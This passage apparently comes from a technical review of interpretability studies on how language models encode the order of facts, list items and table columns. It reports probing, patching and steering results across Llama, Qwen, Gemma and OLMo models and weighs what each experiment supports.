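| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Names and countries | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping the marks on one side made the model give the other person's city almost every time, and swapping them on both sides restored the match. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or higher.

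One difference vector worked for all names and countries, which is good evidence for a shared additive offset (claim 3). The offsets also worked across tasks. With three pairs, vectors from texts that listed all the names before any of the countries gave an accuracy of 0.87, nearly the same as the 0.88 for the task's own vectors. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and random vectors gave 0.31, where chance is 0.33. However, Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound the words directly, without such marks.

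None of this shows that the marks are in order. In LLaMA 13B, Feng and Steinhardt held one pair's mark fixed and moved the other's across a plane that contained the marks they had measured. When the two marks were close together, the model confused the pairs and accuracy fell to about 50%. When they were far apart, the model answered correctly, even with the moved mark at many points that were not the mark of any pair. The model therefore seems to compare marks by distance, which would work with any set of well-separated vectors.

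### Moving a box down the list

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, tested whether the marks record order. They ran Llama 2 7B on 1,000 texts about seven objects in seven boxes, each ending with a question such as "Box Z contains the", and collected the hidden state at "Z" in the question. They computed the principal components of these states without using the order of the boxes. In the middle layers, most clearly in layer 8, the first component ordered the states by the box's place in the list. Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models showed a similar pattern.

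To find out whether the model uses this component, they took questions about the first box and moved the hidden state x at its name to

x′ = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv).

Here B projects onto the first two components, v is a step along the first, β is the number of steps and α is a scaling factor. With the paper's values, v = 2.5 and α = 3, each additional step moves the state another 7.5 along the first component. The term Bx also enlarges the state's original coordinates, but by the same amount regardless of the number of steps.

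In one text the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order, and the question was about the box with the coffee. Steps one to six changed the answer to stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. The third answer should have been coat, but the other five were as predicted.

Dai and colleagues report such results for 18 texts, three for each of six relations. One, two and six steps always produced the expected object. Three, four and five steps missed it in 20 of 54 cases, always by one place, and 17 of those 20 misses went too far. These texts are illustrations and don't give a success rate, but the direction of the misses indicates that either the chosen step was slightly too long or later places lie closer together along the component. According to Dai and colleagues, objects are repeated or skipped because each place covers a range of values, so a step may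 stay within one range or jump over the next. The results therefore support an order along one direction, but not the equal steps of claim 4.

The averages over all texts are better evidence that the component controls the answer (claim 2). They track each object's logit, the score from which the model computes a word's probability. As the number of steps increased, each logit rose and then fell, peaking at roughly the number of steps between the object's box and the first box. An arbitrary disturbance could lower the logit for coffee, but it would be unlikely to raise the logits for the other objects in order. Training a direction to change the answer can produce misleading patches, but this is less of a concern here because principal components don't depend on the model's output. The same step size worked with different objects and boxes, as claim 3 predicts.

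In lists this regular, token position could produce the same pattern. Dai and colleagues used three kinds of padding to rule this out:

- Opening phrases of varying length, such as "I will find out that", moved the whole list. The first component still correlated strongly with order, and its correlation with the length of the phrase was almost zero.
- A run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first pair pushed the other boxes back, so that interjections now stood where those boxes had been. If a step meant "a few tokens later", the edited state would have pointed at an "ah". The edits changed the answers much as before.
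- One fixed statement, such as "the PC is in Box Z", served as padding that they could repeat, so that the second box in one text had the same token position as the third box in another. The first component still told the two apart.

In the last test, the padding consisted of complete statements, so the two boxes followed the same number of commas and differed only in how many different boxes came before them. The component therefore seems to count distinct items, not clauses or delimiters. It also recorded order when there was nothing to bind, since its values for objects and boxes still correlated strongly in texts that mentioned them without putting one in the other.

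This result can be consistent with position independence because the two experiments changed different things. Feng and Steinhardt moved already computed hidden states to new token positions without changing the marks inside them, whereas Dai and colleagues changed the mark and kept the token positions fixed. Both results make sense if the model marks each pair by its place in the list as it reads, and later compares only the marks.

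### From a line to a grid

A list of boxes has one order, but some texts have two. For example, a text might say that Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. "Berlin" belongs to the second person and the second relation, place of residence. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, labelled each place name with both indices, (2, 2) for "Berlin", and looked for them in the hidden state at that word.

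They applied partial least squares regression to the hidden states at layer 15 of Llama 3 8B Instruct. This method finds the few directions along which the hidden states and the labels vary together most strongly, then predicts the labels from the coordinates along those directions. Two to five directions gave a nearly perfect fit, so both indices are linearly decodable (claim 1). In a plot of the two leading directions, the words formed a grid, with persons along one axis and relations along the other. The grid's regularity is weaker evidence for claim 4, because a regression on so few label values can make unevenly spaced points look even.

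The experiment on the model's answers used 10,000 target points spread over this plane. In 50 texts, the researchers moved the hidden state h of each labelled word towards each target point p:

h′ = h + α Wᵀ(p − Wh),

where W projects onto the plane. They then asked a question of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" and recorded the logit of the word they had moved. The question avoids phrases like "is now living in", since the model could find such a phrase in the text and copy the word after it.

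The plane consisted of cells, one for each pair of indices. A word's logit was highest when its hidden state was in its own cell, and fell smoothly as the state moved away from the cell's centre. The cells are therefore regions of a continuous space, not separate slots. This agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a model confuses marks that are close together.

Disturbing the hidden states within the plane greatly reduced the model's accuracy, while disturbing them within a random subspace had little or no effect. The researchers also changed the relation index of "Perm" or the person index of "Jose" in the question by one, which lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the word in the neighbouring cell. These interventions support claim 2 for both indices.

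It is less clear that both axes represent order. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar coordinates, and both were far from "hates being". The researchers also shuffled the facts about the second and third persons but kept each relation's original label. A projection fitted to the shuffled texts still predicted the labels in the original texts with an R² of around 0.8. They conclude that the relation index follows the order in which the text first introduces the relations. But an axis that encoded each relation's meaning would give the same result, so this axis may encode which relation holds as much as when it first appeared.

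The person axis is a better candidate for an ordering code. In a test with texts about a nurse and a CEO, the meaning of the words made almost no difference to how well the method identified which person a word like "female" described. It was 95% accurate when the text matched the stereotype and 94% accurate when the text contradicted it.

Dai and colleagues also tried one projection on texts about different subjects. Its R² on new subjects varied, but improved when they first added the average difference between the hidden states for the two subjects. Their formula computes this difference separately for each cell, which moves the cell's average exactly onto the average of the corresponding cell in the other texts. The projection can then recover the indices however irregular the original arrangement was. The improvement therefore does not establish that a single difference works for every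 cell, a result that would support claim 3.

### The order of passages in a novel

Pairs in a short list are easy to tell apart. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) studied order in a much longer text. They gave two Llama 3.1 models all of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 93,000 tokens, then showed them two 50-word passages and asked which came first. The models' accuracy was near chance for passages close together but at least 70% for passages far apart. The results hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, so the models did not depend on the plot.

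To find the source of this ability, Pink and colleagues examined the vectors that each attention head reads and writes. They had the models read 60,000 random nouns and computed the first principal component of each head's vectors for successive passages. They then tested whether the same direction sorted passages from other texts, including a parliamentary debate. The heads that stood out were head 11 of layer 8 in the 8-billion-parameter model and head 21 of layer 14 in the 70-billion-parameter model. In each, one direction sorted the passages both when the model first read them and when they reappeared in the question. Each head attends from the repeated passage back to the original, which brings back information about when the original occurred.

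To test whether the models use this direction, the researchers removed the component along it from the head's output at the repeated passages. This reduced accuracy by 10–15% in both models, to near chance. In the smaller model, no other head was necessary in this way. Multiplying the component by 1.75 raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%. These results support claim 2 with a single dimension, although the direction lies in one head's output and not in the full hidden state. They don't bear on claim 4, because the researchers measured order by rank correlation, which ignores the size of the steps.

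The time code is also not strictly a code for structural position, because later passages always have higher token positions and the experiment had no separate items to count. It is closer to the absolute-position signals described at the start than to the marks on boxes. The model still learned this code, since a model with random weights had little of it, and the code became stronger when the researchers switched off rotary encoding in the smaller model.

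### Pointers in long lists

In the novel, the models could order distant passages but not neighbouring ones, as one would expect from a blurred position code. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found similar blurring in lists of up to twenty items and showed what models use instead.

They started from an account that Prakash and colleagues had given earlier in 2025, in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In this account, when a model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?", the hidden state at "pie" contains information about its whole group, "Ann loves pie", including a mark for the group's place in the order. The question about Ann brings the same mark into the hidden state at its last token. An attention head then finds the matching mark and retrieves "pie". The mark at "pie" serves as an address, and the mark at the end of the question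 serves as a pointer to it. The evidence came from texts with two or three groups and from questions about the last word in a group. With so few places, these tests can show that a model uses ordering marks, but they reveal little about how the marks are arranged.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three things that a pointer could contain:

- In the positional mechanism, it contains the group's place in the list, and the model retrieves the answer from the group at that place.
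- In the lexical mechanism, it contains the word named in the question, and the model retrieves the answer from the group with that word.
- In the reflexive mechanism, it refers to the answer itself, and the model retrieves that word if it occurs in the text.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because the causal mask prevents a token's hidden state from containing information about later tokens. To answer "Who loves tea?" from "Tim loves tea", the model must retrieve "Tim", which comes before "tea". The hidden state at "Tim" cannot contain any information about the tea, so a search for "tea" would not find "Tim". But the state at "tea" can store a reference back to "Tim", which the model can use to answer the question.

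In an ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. The researchers therefore used pairs of texts in which a patched pointer leads to a different answer under each mechanism. For example, the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and a question about Tim. The patched state comes from the last token of another text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann.

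| What the patched state contains | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Positional pointer: second group | jam |
| Lexical pointer: Ann | ale |
| Reflexive pointer: "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

"Pie" is also the correct answer in the other text, so the patch might have carried the finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" there with "cod", a word absent from the original text. When they patched the last layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. One layer later, after retrieval had begun, the same patch made the model answer "cod".

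With twenty groups, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when the patched place was at the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when the place was in the middle. Many of the other answers named groups near the patched place, with fewer naming groups farther away. Where the positional mechanism was weak, the model relied more on the other two mechanisms, mainly the reflexive one if the answer was the first word of its group and mainly the lexical one if it was the last. The pattern was consistent across nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

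The researchers summarised these results in a formula for the logit of the answer from group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

The indices i_P, i_L and i_R identify the groups that the three pointers lead to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on the place. Each square bracket equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each favour a single group. Their weights also depend on the place. The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B and compared its predicted probabilities with the model's on a scale where 1 means identical.

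| Prediction | Similarity to the model's probabilities |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with a positional pointer that favours exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive mechanisms only | 0.67 |
| The same probability for every group | 0.50 |
| A positional pointer that favours exactly one group, and nothing else | 0.44 |

An exact positional pointer on its own did worse than a uniform guess, because it assigned all the probability to one group when the model often chose another. Leaving out position altogether also made the prediction much worse. The model therefore uses order, but in long lists the order code only narrows the choice to a set of neighbouring groups.

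Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify a group's position from hidden states. The classifiers separated the first and last groups well but often confused those in the middle, and the confusion increased with the number of groups. A high score on a list of three or seven items may therefore not carry over to a list of twenty, which limits what the earlier experiments can show about claim 1.

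The blurring also complicates claim 4. If places were evenly spaced along a line, with equal noise around each, the bell curve should have about the same width everywhere except near the two ends. In the fitted formula, it widened towards the middle of the list and then narrowed again, so places in the middle must lie closer together, have noisier marks, or both. The patches replaced the entire hidden state at the last token, so they can't distinguish between these explanations or test whether position has its own subspace (claim 2).

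A list of twenty groups is also a longer text than a list of three, and the extra length might itself weaken the order code. To test this, the researchers added neutral sentences to the shorter lists until all had the same length. The results stayed close to those without padding, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens. But as they added much more text between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of padding, the positional mechanism carried almost no information about groups in the first half of the list, except the first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

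## Does a question reach a fact through its place in the list?

The patches on long lists showed that the hidden state at the end of a question can contain a pointer to a place, but not what form this pointer takes. Zhou studied the same hidden state and proposed the formula behind claim 3, with an error term added. If the question is about the fact at place p in a list C, then

h(C, p) = c + aₚ + ε.

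Here c is the context offset, aₚ is the fact address, and the error ε should be small. Under the hypothesis, the later layers should also answer with whatever the list states at place p when the hidden state is c + aₚ.

### Predictions and first results

Suppose Alice's fact comes first and Bob's second. Changing the question from Alice to Bob changes the hidden state by

h(C, 2) − h(C, 1) = (c + a₂) − (c + a₁) = a₂ − a₁,

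apart from the errors. The context offset cancels, so the shift should be the same in a list about Petra and Freya. If the two sentences trade places, the change from Alice to Bob leads from the second fact to the first, and the shift should be the exact opposite, a₁ − a₂. Adding a₂ − a₁ to the hidden state for a question about the first fact of a new list gives c + a₂, so the model should answer with that list's second food.

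A model that represented the question by the name in it would fail all three tests. The shift in its representation when the question changes from Alice to Bob would differ from the shift from Petra to Freya, would stay the same when the sentences are swapped, and would not work in a list about other people.

Zhou averaged the shift over a set of calibration lists and called the result the ordinal vector. The main tests used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on lists with new names and new foods. Zhou fixed one layer for each model beforehand (20, 22 and 15 respectively, counting from zero).

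| Measurement | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the shift in a new list and the ordinal vector | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Cosine between the ordinal vectors of original and reversed lists | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| Variance between questions that the addresses explain | 66% | 29% | 49% |
| Intended answers after adding the ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Intended answers after adding a random vector of the same length | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |
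| Intended answers after inserting the model's own state for the intended question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

The reversal is more informative than the high cosines for new names. In the calibration lists, a woman always came first in the original order, so the shift could partly reflect a change from a woman's name to a man's. That part would stay the same when the sentences trade places, whereas the difference between two addresses changes sign. If the two shifts are equally long, the part that doesn't change sign makes up (1 + cosine)/2 of their squared length, which is 3.5% in Qwen, 9% in Gemma and 7.5% in Llama.

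To measure the variance explained, Zhou subtracted from each hidden state the average over all four questions about the same list, which removes the context offset. Zhou then used the average for each place, taken from other lists, as the prediction. The formula describes Qwen fairly well but leaves 71% of the variance unexplained in Gemma, partly because Gemma has already begun to retrieve the answer at layer 22. When Zhou only rearranged the same four names and foods, the requested food explained 43% of Gemma's variance and the place only 22%. The named person explained almost nothing in any of the three models.

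### Moving the answer in a new list

The steering test used lists of four facts because, with only two, any disturbance that made the model miss the right answer would leave only one other food to name. One list began "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Adding the first-to-second-place vector to the question about Petra should change the answer to "amaranth". Zhou tested all twelve moves between the four places on 64 new sets of names and foods, with 12,288 cases per model, and counted an answer only if all of it was right.

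The ordinal vector succeeded 87% as often as the model's own state for the intended question in Qwen, 56% as often in Gemma and 39% as often in Llama. These rates support the claim that a low-dimensional subspace affects behaviour (claim 2). They also support a shared additive offset (claim 3), to the extent that one vector works in lists with different content.

The question's wording can't explain the effect. When Zhou computed the shift from the questions alone, adding it never produced the intended answer. A vector computed from a list of the names in the right order, but without the foods, produced it in at most 3.9% of cases. Vectors from the full lists, scaled to the same length, produced it in 71.3% of cases in Qwen, 41.7% in Gemma and 10.3% in Llama.

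Zhou also replaced the whole hidden state with one from a different list. If the other list's question was about its third fact, for example, the model should now name the third food in its own list. Qwen did so in 80.9% of cases, Gemma in 72.0% and Llama in 51.3%. With the ordinal vector, the rates on the same lists were only 55.5%, 44.3% and 25.8%. The whole state therefore contains information about place that is missing from the average shift, so claim 3 holds only approximately.

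Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found a similar shared shift in small networks trained from scratch. Each input contained two pairs, such as a person and a trait, and then repeated one person's name. They averaged the hidden state at the repeated name separately for first and second pairs, and added the difference between the two averages to the hidden state in new cases. The model then gave the other person's trait every time, even for names that had not contributed to the averages. Because each input had only two pairs, the experiment can't show how a longer sequence of places is arranged.

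### Facts, names, sentences and tokens

When each fact in a list names one person, the person's position among the names is the same as the fact's position in the list. Zhou separated the two positions by using lists in which two people share a fact. In one list, Alice and Bob both eat the apple, then Carol eats the pear, Dave the plum and Emma the fig. Carol is the third person but appears in the second fact. For questions where the two positions differed, the hidden state was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the one for the person's position in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama.

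Steering gave the same result. To change the answer from Carol's food to Emma's, one could treat Carol as second and add a₄ − a₂, or treat her as third and use a vector that starts from a₃. Vectors chosen by counting facts produced the intended answer in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama. Vectors chosen by counting names produced the answer predicted by that count in 0.0% of cases in each model.

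In these lists, the model could still identify a fact by its distance from the question. To separate order from distance, Zhou lengthened some facts, put filler lines between others, or inserted a paragraph before the question, and then applied vectors calibrated on regular lists. When order and distance predicted different answers, the models gave the one predicted by order more often than the one predicted by the calibrated distance from the question, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. A second comparison, which used the change in distance instead, gave margins of 61, 65 and 18 points.

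Short paragraphs tested whether the vectors track a fact's place among the facts or among the sentences. Each paragraph stated the four facts with varied verbs and scattered two or three unrelated sentences among them, so the later facts had higher positions among the sentences than among the facts. Vectors from the regular lists still worked in 44.5% of cases in Qwen, 42.4% in Gemma and 14.0% in Llama, compared with 80.5%, 52.2% and 29.3% in lists with the same people and foods. The addresses carry over to prose, but less reliably in Qwen and Llama.

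Zhou also tested whether an address depends on the length of the list by cutting lists of eight facts short after the second or any later fact and recomputing the addresses. The vector from the first address to a later one kept its direction, with a median cosine of 0.99, though it deviated slightly for the last fact of a shortened list. The spacing of the addresses also followed the count from the beginning of the list, not from the end.

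### A shared tetrahedron

In lists of four facts, the four addresses form the corners of a tetrahedron in a three-dimensional subspace. Any four points fit into some three-dimensional subspace, but different lists share the same one. A subspace fitted to the calibration lists contained 69% of the squared length of the shifts in new lists in Qwen, 33% in Gemma and 52% in Llama. The best three-dimensional subspace for those shifts contained 70%, 41% and 60%, and a random one contained 0.1%. The subspaces for six relations, such as eating a dish or owning an animal, also nearly coincided.

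Zhou reports that ordinal vectors compose: the vector from first to second place plus the vector from second to third is almost the same as the vector from first to third. This may sound like evidence for a straight line, but the differences between any fixed points add up, because

(a₂ − a₁) + (a₃ − a₂) = a₃ − a₁.

For example, the steps between the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) meet at a right angle, yet their sum leads from the first point to the last. Zhou estimated the three vectors from separate lists, so they did not have to add up exactly, and found cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. But averages over enough lists would add up even if the shifts in individual lists differed widely. The high cosines show that a few sets of names are enough for a stable average. The evidence that individual lists share the addresses comes from the shifts in new lists.

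A straight-line code (claim 4) also requires the steps a₂ − a₁, a₃ − a₂ and a₄ − a₃ to be the same vector. Zhou compared vectors for mismatched pairs of places and found cosines of 0.18 to 0.38, whereas any two forward moves along a line would have a cosine of one.

The lists with two subjects in one fact are also evidence against equal steps. Counting names makes Carol third and Dave fourth, so the vector for a move from Carol to Dave is a₄ − a₃, although Carol's question is really at a₂. If the steps were equal, a₄ − a₃ would equal a₃ − a₂ and would still change the answer from Carol's pear to Dave's plum. The same would hold for every case in Zhou's comparison, because the count of names is always exactly one too high. But these vectors almost never produced the predicted answer, and most answers did not change.

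Lists about two people and two activities offer another test. One list stated that Alice eats the apple, Alice carries the pear, Bob eats the plum and Bob carries the peach. Moving from Alice's apple to Bob's peach changes both the person and the activity. If Zhou's formula is right, the vector for the joint change differs from the sum of the two separate changes by

a₄ − a₃ − a₂ + a₁,

which is zero if the steps are equal. The measured difference was more than half as long as the joint vector in all three models. It pointed partly in the direction that the addresses predict, with average cosines between 0.38 and 0.47. In Qwen the joint vector produced the intended answer in 68.5% of cases, and the sum of the separate vectors in 43.8%. The moderate cosines also leave room for a contribution from the person or the activity that the place doesn't explain.

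These results are compatible with the single ordering component that Dai and colleagues found at the name of a box, because the corners of a tetrahedron can have increasing coordinates along one direction, just as points on a half circle can.

### Why later facts are harder to reach

Lists of eight facts show more about the arrangement, because eight points could occupy up to seven dimensions. The first two principal components explained 58% of the variance among the eight addresses in Qwen, 84% in Gemma and 77% in Llama. The addresses formed a chain in the order of the facts, but later neighbours were closer together. The gap between the seventh and eighth addresses was 44% of the gap between the first and second in Qwen, 13% in Gemma and 25% in Llama.

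Addresses that are close together should be harder to reach if hidden states scatter around them. Suppose the scatter has standard deviation σ in every direction and the later layers use the nearest address. A state is then closer to a particular neighbouring address than to its own in about 2% of cases if the two addresses are 4σ apart, and in about 31% if they are σ apart. Zhou's measurements fit this account. Across lists of four, six and eight facts, an address's distance from its nearest neighbour explained 82% of the within-model variation in how often steering reached it.

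In Qwen, steering to the first fact worked in 82–95% of cases. The rate fell towards the middle and rose again at the last fact in eight of nine combinations of model and list length. The last address has a close neighbour on only one side, which may explain the rise. Crowding among addresses may also contribute to the blurring that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in the middle of lists of twenty, although Zhou measured distances only in lists of up to eight.

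The first fact may have an advantage because the model reads in one direction. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that a recurrent network trained to recall lists strongly favoured the first items. T5, whose encoder can attend to the whole list at once, showed no such preference. The experiment measured recall but not the geometry of hidden states.

### Which layers share the addresses

The formula holds only in part of each model. In the first layer, the named person explains nearly all of the variance between questions about the same names. In later layers the place in the list explains the most, and towards the output the requested content does. Order is already readable in layers before those where editing the question's last token can change the answer, so a probe in these early layers would detect a code that the model has not yet used at that token.

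In Qwen, the ordinal vector changed at least 10% of answers only between layers 18 and 22 of 28. In Gemma, the vector stopped working after layer 22. On the lists used for this comparison, its success rate fell from 44.3% at layer 22 to zero at layer 23, although inserting the model's own state for the intended question still worked in 96% of cases.

In an intermediate stage between layers 17 and 21 of Llama, the ordinal vector worked in less than 1% of cases, but whole states from other lists still led to the right place in 30–36%. Llama's hidden states therefore still contain the place at these layers, but no longer as a vector that different lists share, so claim 3 fails there.

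At still later layers, hidden states patched in from another list carry part of that list's answer. In one Gemma example, the original answer was "apple crumble", the other list's answer was "baked trout", and the intended answer after patching was "pear tart". Patching at layer 22 produced "pear tart", but patching at layer 33 produced "baked apple crumble".

### From names to order during training

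Zhou repeated the tests on ten versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from different stages of training. The next table gives the results for six of them. The last two columns and both columns of cosines are for layer 16.

| Training tokens | Cosine for new names | Cosine for reversed facts | Variance explained by place, best layer | Correct answers without an edit | Intended answers, ordinal vector | Intended answers, random vector |
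|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 17 billion | 0.37 | 0.25 | 29% | 24.9% | 16.3% | 16.0% |
| 42 billion | 0.70 | −0.61 | 52% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 14.6% |
| 210 billion | 0.79 | −0.74 | 74% | 67.4% | 50.1% | 9.3% |
| 3.9 trillion | 0.77 | −0.59 | 66% | 89.2% | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| Released model | 0.85 | −0.78 | 71% | 92.4% | 33.1% | 1.8% |

After 5 billion training tokens, the shift between two questions depended on the names and stayed the same when the facts traded places, as expected if the model was encoding the named person. By 42 billion tokens, the shift reversed when the facts traded places. The order code began to form before the model could use it. At 17 billion tokens, place in the list already explained 29% of the variance, but the model still answered no better than if it had guessed among the four foods.

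The effect of steering at layer 16 peaked at 210 billion tokens and then fell, even as the model's answers improved. Part of the decline comes from measuring at a fixed layer, because which layers share the addresses changed during training. Inserting the model's own state for the intended question also became less effective at layer 16, and its effect recovered only in the released model. Since all ten versions come from one training run, other models might develop differently.

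Li and Webb saw a related switch in models that completed patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens. Models trained on 50 or 100 different tokens first solved the task using statistics about those tokens and developed a code for the abstract roles much later. With 500 or more tokens, accuracy improved as the abstract code developed. A varied vocabulary may help a model learn a code that doesn't depend on particular words. That would fit the early switch in OLMo, although Li and Webb's task does not test places in a list.

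### How far the result extends

Zhou found ordinal vectors that affect answers in Qwen models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Success rates ranged from 34.6% to 84.1%, with no upward trend with size. The vectors also worked in base models, so instruction tuning is not necessary. The weak transfer in Llama-3.1-8B does not seem typical of its family, because the smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached 51.5%.

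All these tests edit only the last token before the answer, and in some lists that token has limited control over Llama's answer. When Zhou rearranged the facts about two people and two activities, even inserting the state Llama itself produces for the intended question changed the person in only 29.8% of cases and the activity in 11.8%. The ordinal vector's failure in such lists would be weak evidence about how Llama represents order, because the information that determines the answer may bypass the edited token.

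Place matters less in longer lists. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) applied Gur-Arieh and colleagues' patches to lists of twenty groups in the same three models. The patched place determined the answer in 36.0% of cases in Qwen, 24.1% in Llama and 22.4% in Gemma, at nearly the same layers Zhou chose.

Enouen and Galhotra also found that reliance on place depends on the model's design. Some newer models apply rotary encoding differently across layers, or omit it from the layers that can attend to the whole text. To isolate the effect, they compared small models with the same training but different encodings. Limiting some layers to nearby tokens did not reduce the use of place. When they also removed rotary encoding from the remaining layers, the ratio of answers determined by place to answers determined by words was 0.14, compared with 0.30 in the standard design. The accuracy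 of a linear probe for an item's place among twenty fell from 94.8% to 82.7%, while a probe for the object in each box remained about 99% accurate.

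## Are the columns of a table spaced evenly along a line?

A list has one order, but a table has two, and a model reads the whole table as a single sequence of tokens. Here is a small table in Markdown, a plain-text format that separates cells with a pipe character:

```
name | fruit | drink | city | pet
Alice | apple | tea | Rome | cat
Bob | pear | milk | Oslo | dog
```

To name Bob's drink, a model has to find the right row and then the right cell in it. The row begins with "Bob", so the model can find it by matching the name in the question. But "drink" does not occur in Bob's row, so the model has to work out that "drink" heads the third column and that "milk" is the third cell after the line break.

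If models store the column as evenly spaced points along one direction (claim 4), adding a fixed vector once should change the answer from "milk" to "Oslo", and adding it twice should change the answer to "dog". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?* and concluded that the columns are equally spaced along a line.

### Finding the row and the column

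Zhang and colleagues generated 500 tables with 4 to 20 rows and 4 to 20 columns, and filled them with random values so that models could not answer from memory. Each question named one row and one column. Most of the results are for Qwen3-4B, which answered 90% of the questions correctly. The researchers patched hidden states between runs with different questions and found three stages:

- In layers 1 to 16, patches had the largest effect at the words in the question that name the row and the column. The model matches these words to the headers in the table.
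- In layers 17 to 23, the effect moved to the target cell.
- From layer 24 on, patches had little effect at any of the tokens, which the researchers attribute to the model having already found the answer and begun to pass it on to the last token.

The model relies on different attention heads to find rows and columns. The researchers identified the 20 heads that attend most strongly from the row's name in the question to the same name in the table. Setting their output to zero cut accuracy from 94.4% to 5.2%. Doing the same to the 20 corresponding heads for column names lowered accuracy by only 6.6 percentage points, less than the 13.8 points for 20 random heads. The model therefore seems to find the row by its name and the column in some other way, and counting is an obvious candidate.

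*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sequence in 16 models answering questions about real tables. Attention covered the whole table in early layers, narrowed to a few relevant cells in the middle layers and widened again towards the output. Both studies also found differences between model families. Zhang and colleagues found that patching the table's tokens had almost no effect in Llama models, and suggest that the last token retrieves the answer directly from the table. When Wang and colleagues blocked attention to the table in the last quarter of the layers, Llama-based models lost little accuracy, but Qwen-based models lost about as much as when it was blocked in earlier layers. The idea that the target cell stores its own coordinates may therefore fit only the Qwen models.

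Zhang and colleagues also looked for column numbers in the attention heads. They averaged each head's query vectors over questions about column j and its key vectors over cells in column l. They applied the rotary encoding to both averages, using the column numbers j and l in place of token positions. In 20 heads, most of them in layers 17 to 23, the resulting scores were highest when the two columns matched.

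This is weak evidence that the heads encode columns. The researchers chose the 20 heads because they had the largest contrast between matching and non-matching columns, so the selection favoured the result. The rotation could also produce the pattern by itself. If a head's average query and key were the same for every column, the score after the rotation would still depend on l − j, and it would be highest where l = j in a head that gives higher scores to nearby tokens.

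### What the probes measured

The probes give more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict each cell's row and column from its hidden state. Both worked best at layer 17, with an R² of 0.954 for columns and 0.809 for rows. The predicted column rose along each row and dropped back to its starting value at every line break. This reset rules out a code for the token index or the total pipe count, because both keep rising through the whole table. The predicted row stayed roughly constant within each line and rose at the line break.

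However, the probes did not predict column numbers. Zhang and colleagues scaled each target by the size of the table, so that the first column was always 0 and the last always 1. If c is the column number counted from zero and C is the number of columns, the target is

z = c/(C − 1).

The third column is therefore at 0.67 in a four-column table and at 0.11 in a twenty-column table. A probe for this target measures the fraction of the row that has passed, which is one of the quantities an experiment has to separate from structural position.

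If every column added the same vector u to the hidden state, no linear probe could recover the fraction exactly across tables of different widths. The output of a probe w would rise by w·u per column in every table, but the fraction rises by 1/3 per column in a table of four columns and by 1/19 in a table of twenty. The R² of 0.954 therefore supports linear decodability (claim 1) for a column's relative place in its row, but is little evidence on whether the steps are equal.

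A probe given only the column number could predict the fraction with an R² of at most about 0.74, if tables have 4 to 20 columns and each width is equally common. The probe reached 0.954, so it must also have used information about the table's width. That information is available because the model processes the whole header line before it reaches the other rows.

The same limit of 0.74 applies to rows, but the causal mask hides the later rows, so a score of 0.809 is surprisingly high. One possible explanation is the data split, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a random split of tokens, not tables, into training and test sets. Cells from one table could then be in both sets, and a probe that identified the table could partly predict its length.

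### Counting delimiters

The researchers propose that the model counts delimiters, which in Markdown are the pipes. Probes at the pipes reached an R² above 0.95 in the first layers, while probes at the cells became accurate only after layer 15. The same delay appeared when the researchers wrote the tables with commas or HTML tags. This delay is consistent with a count that forms at the delimiters and then spreads to the cells. But pipes are easier to probe, because every pipe is the same token, while the cells contain different words that the probe has to ignore.

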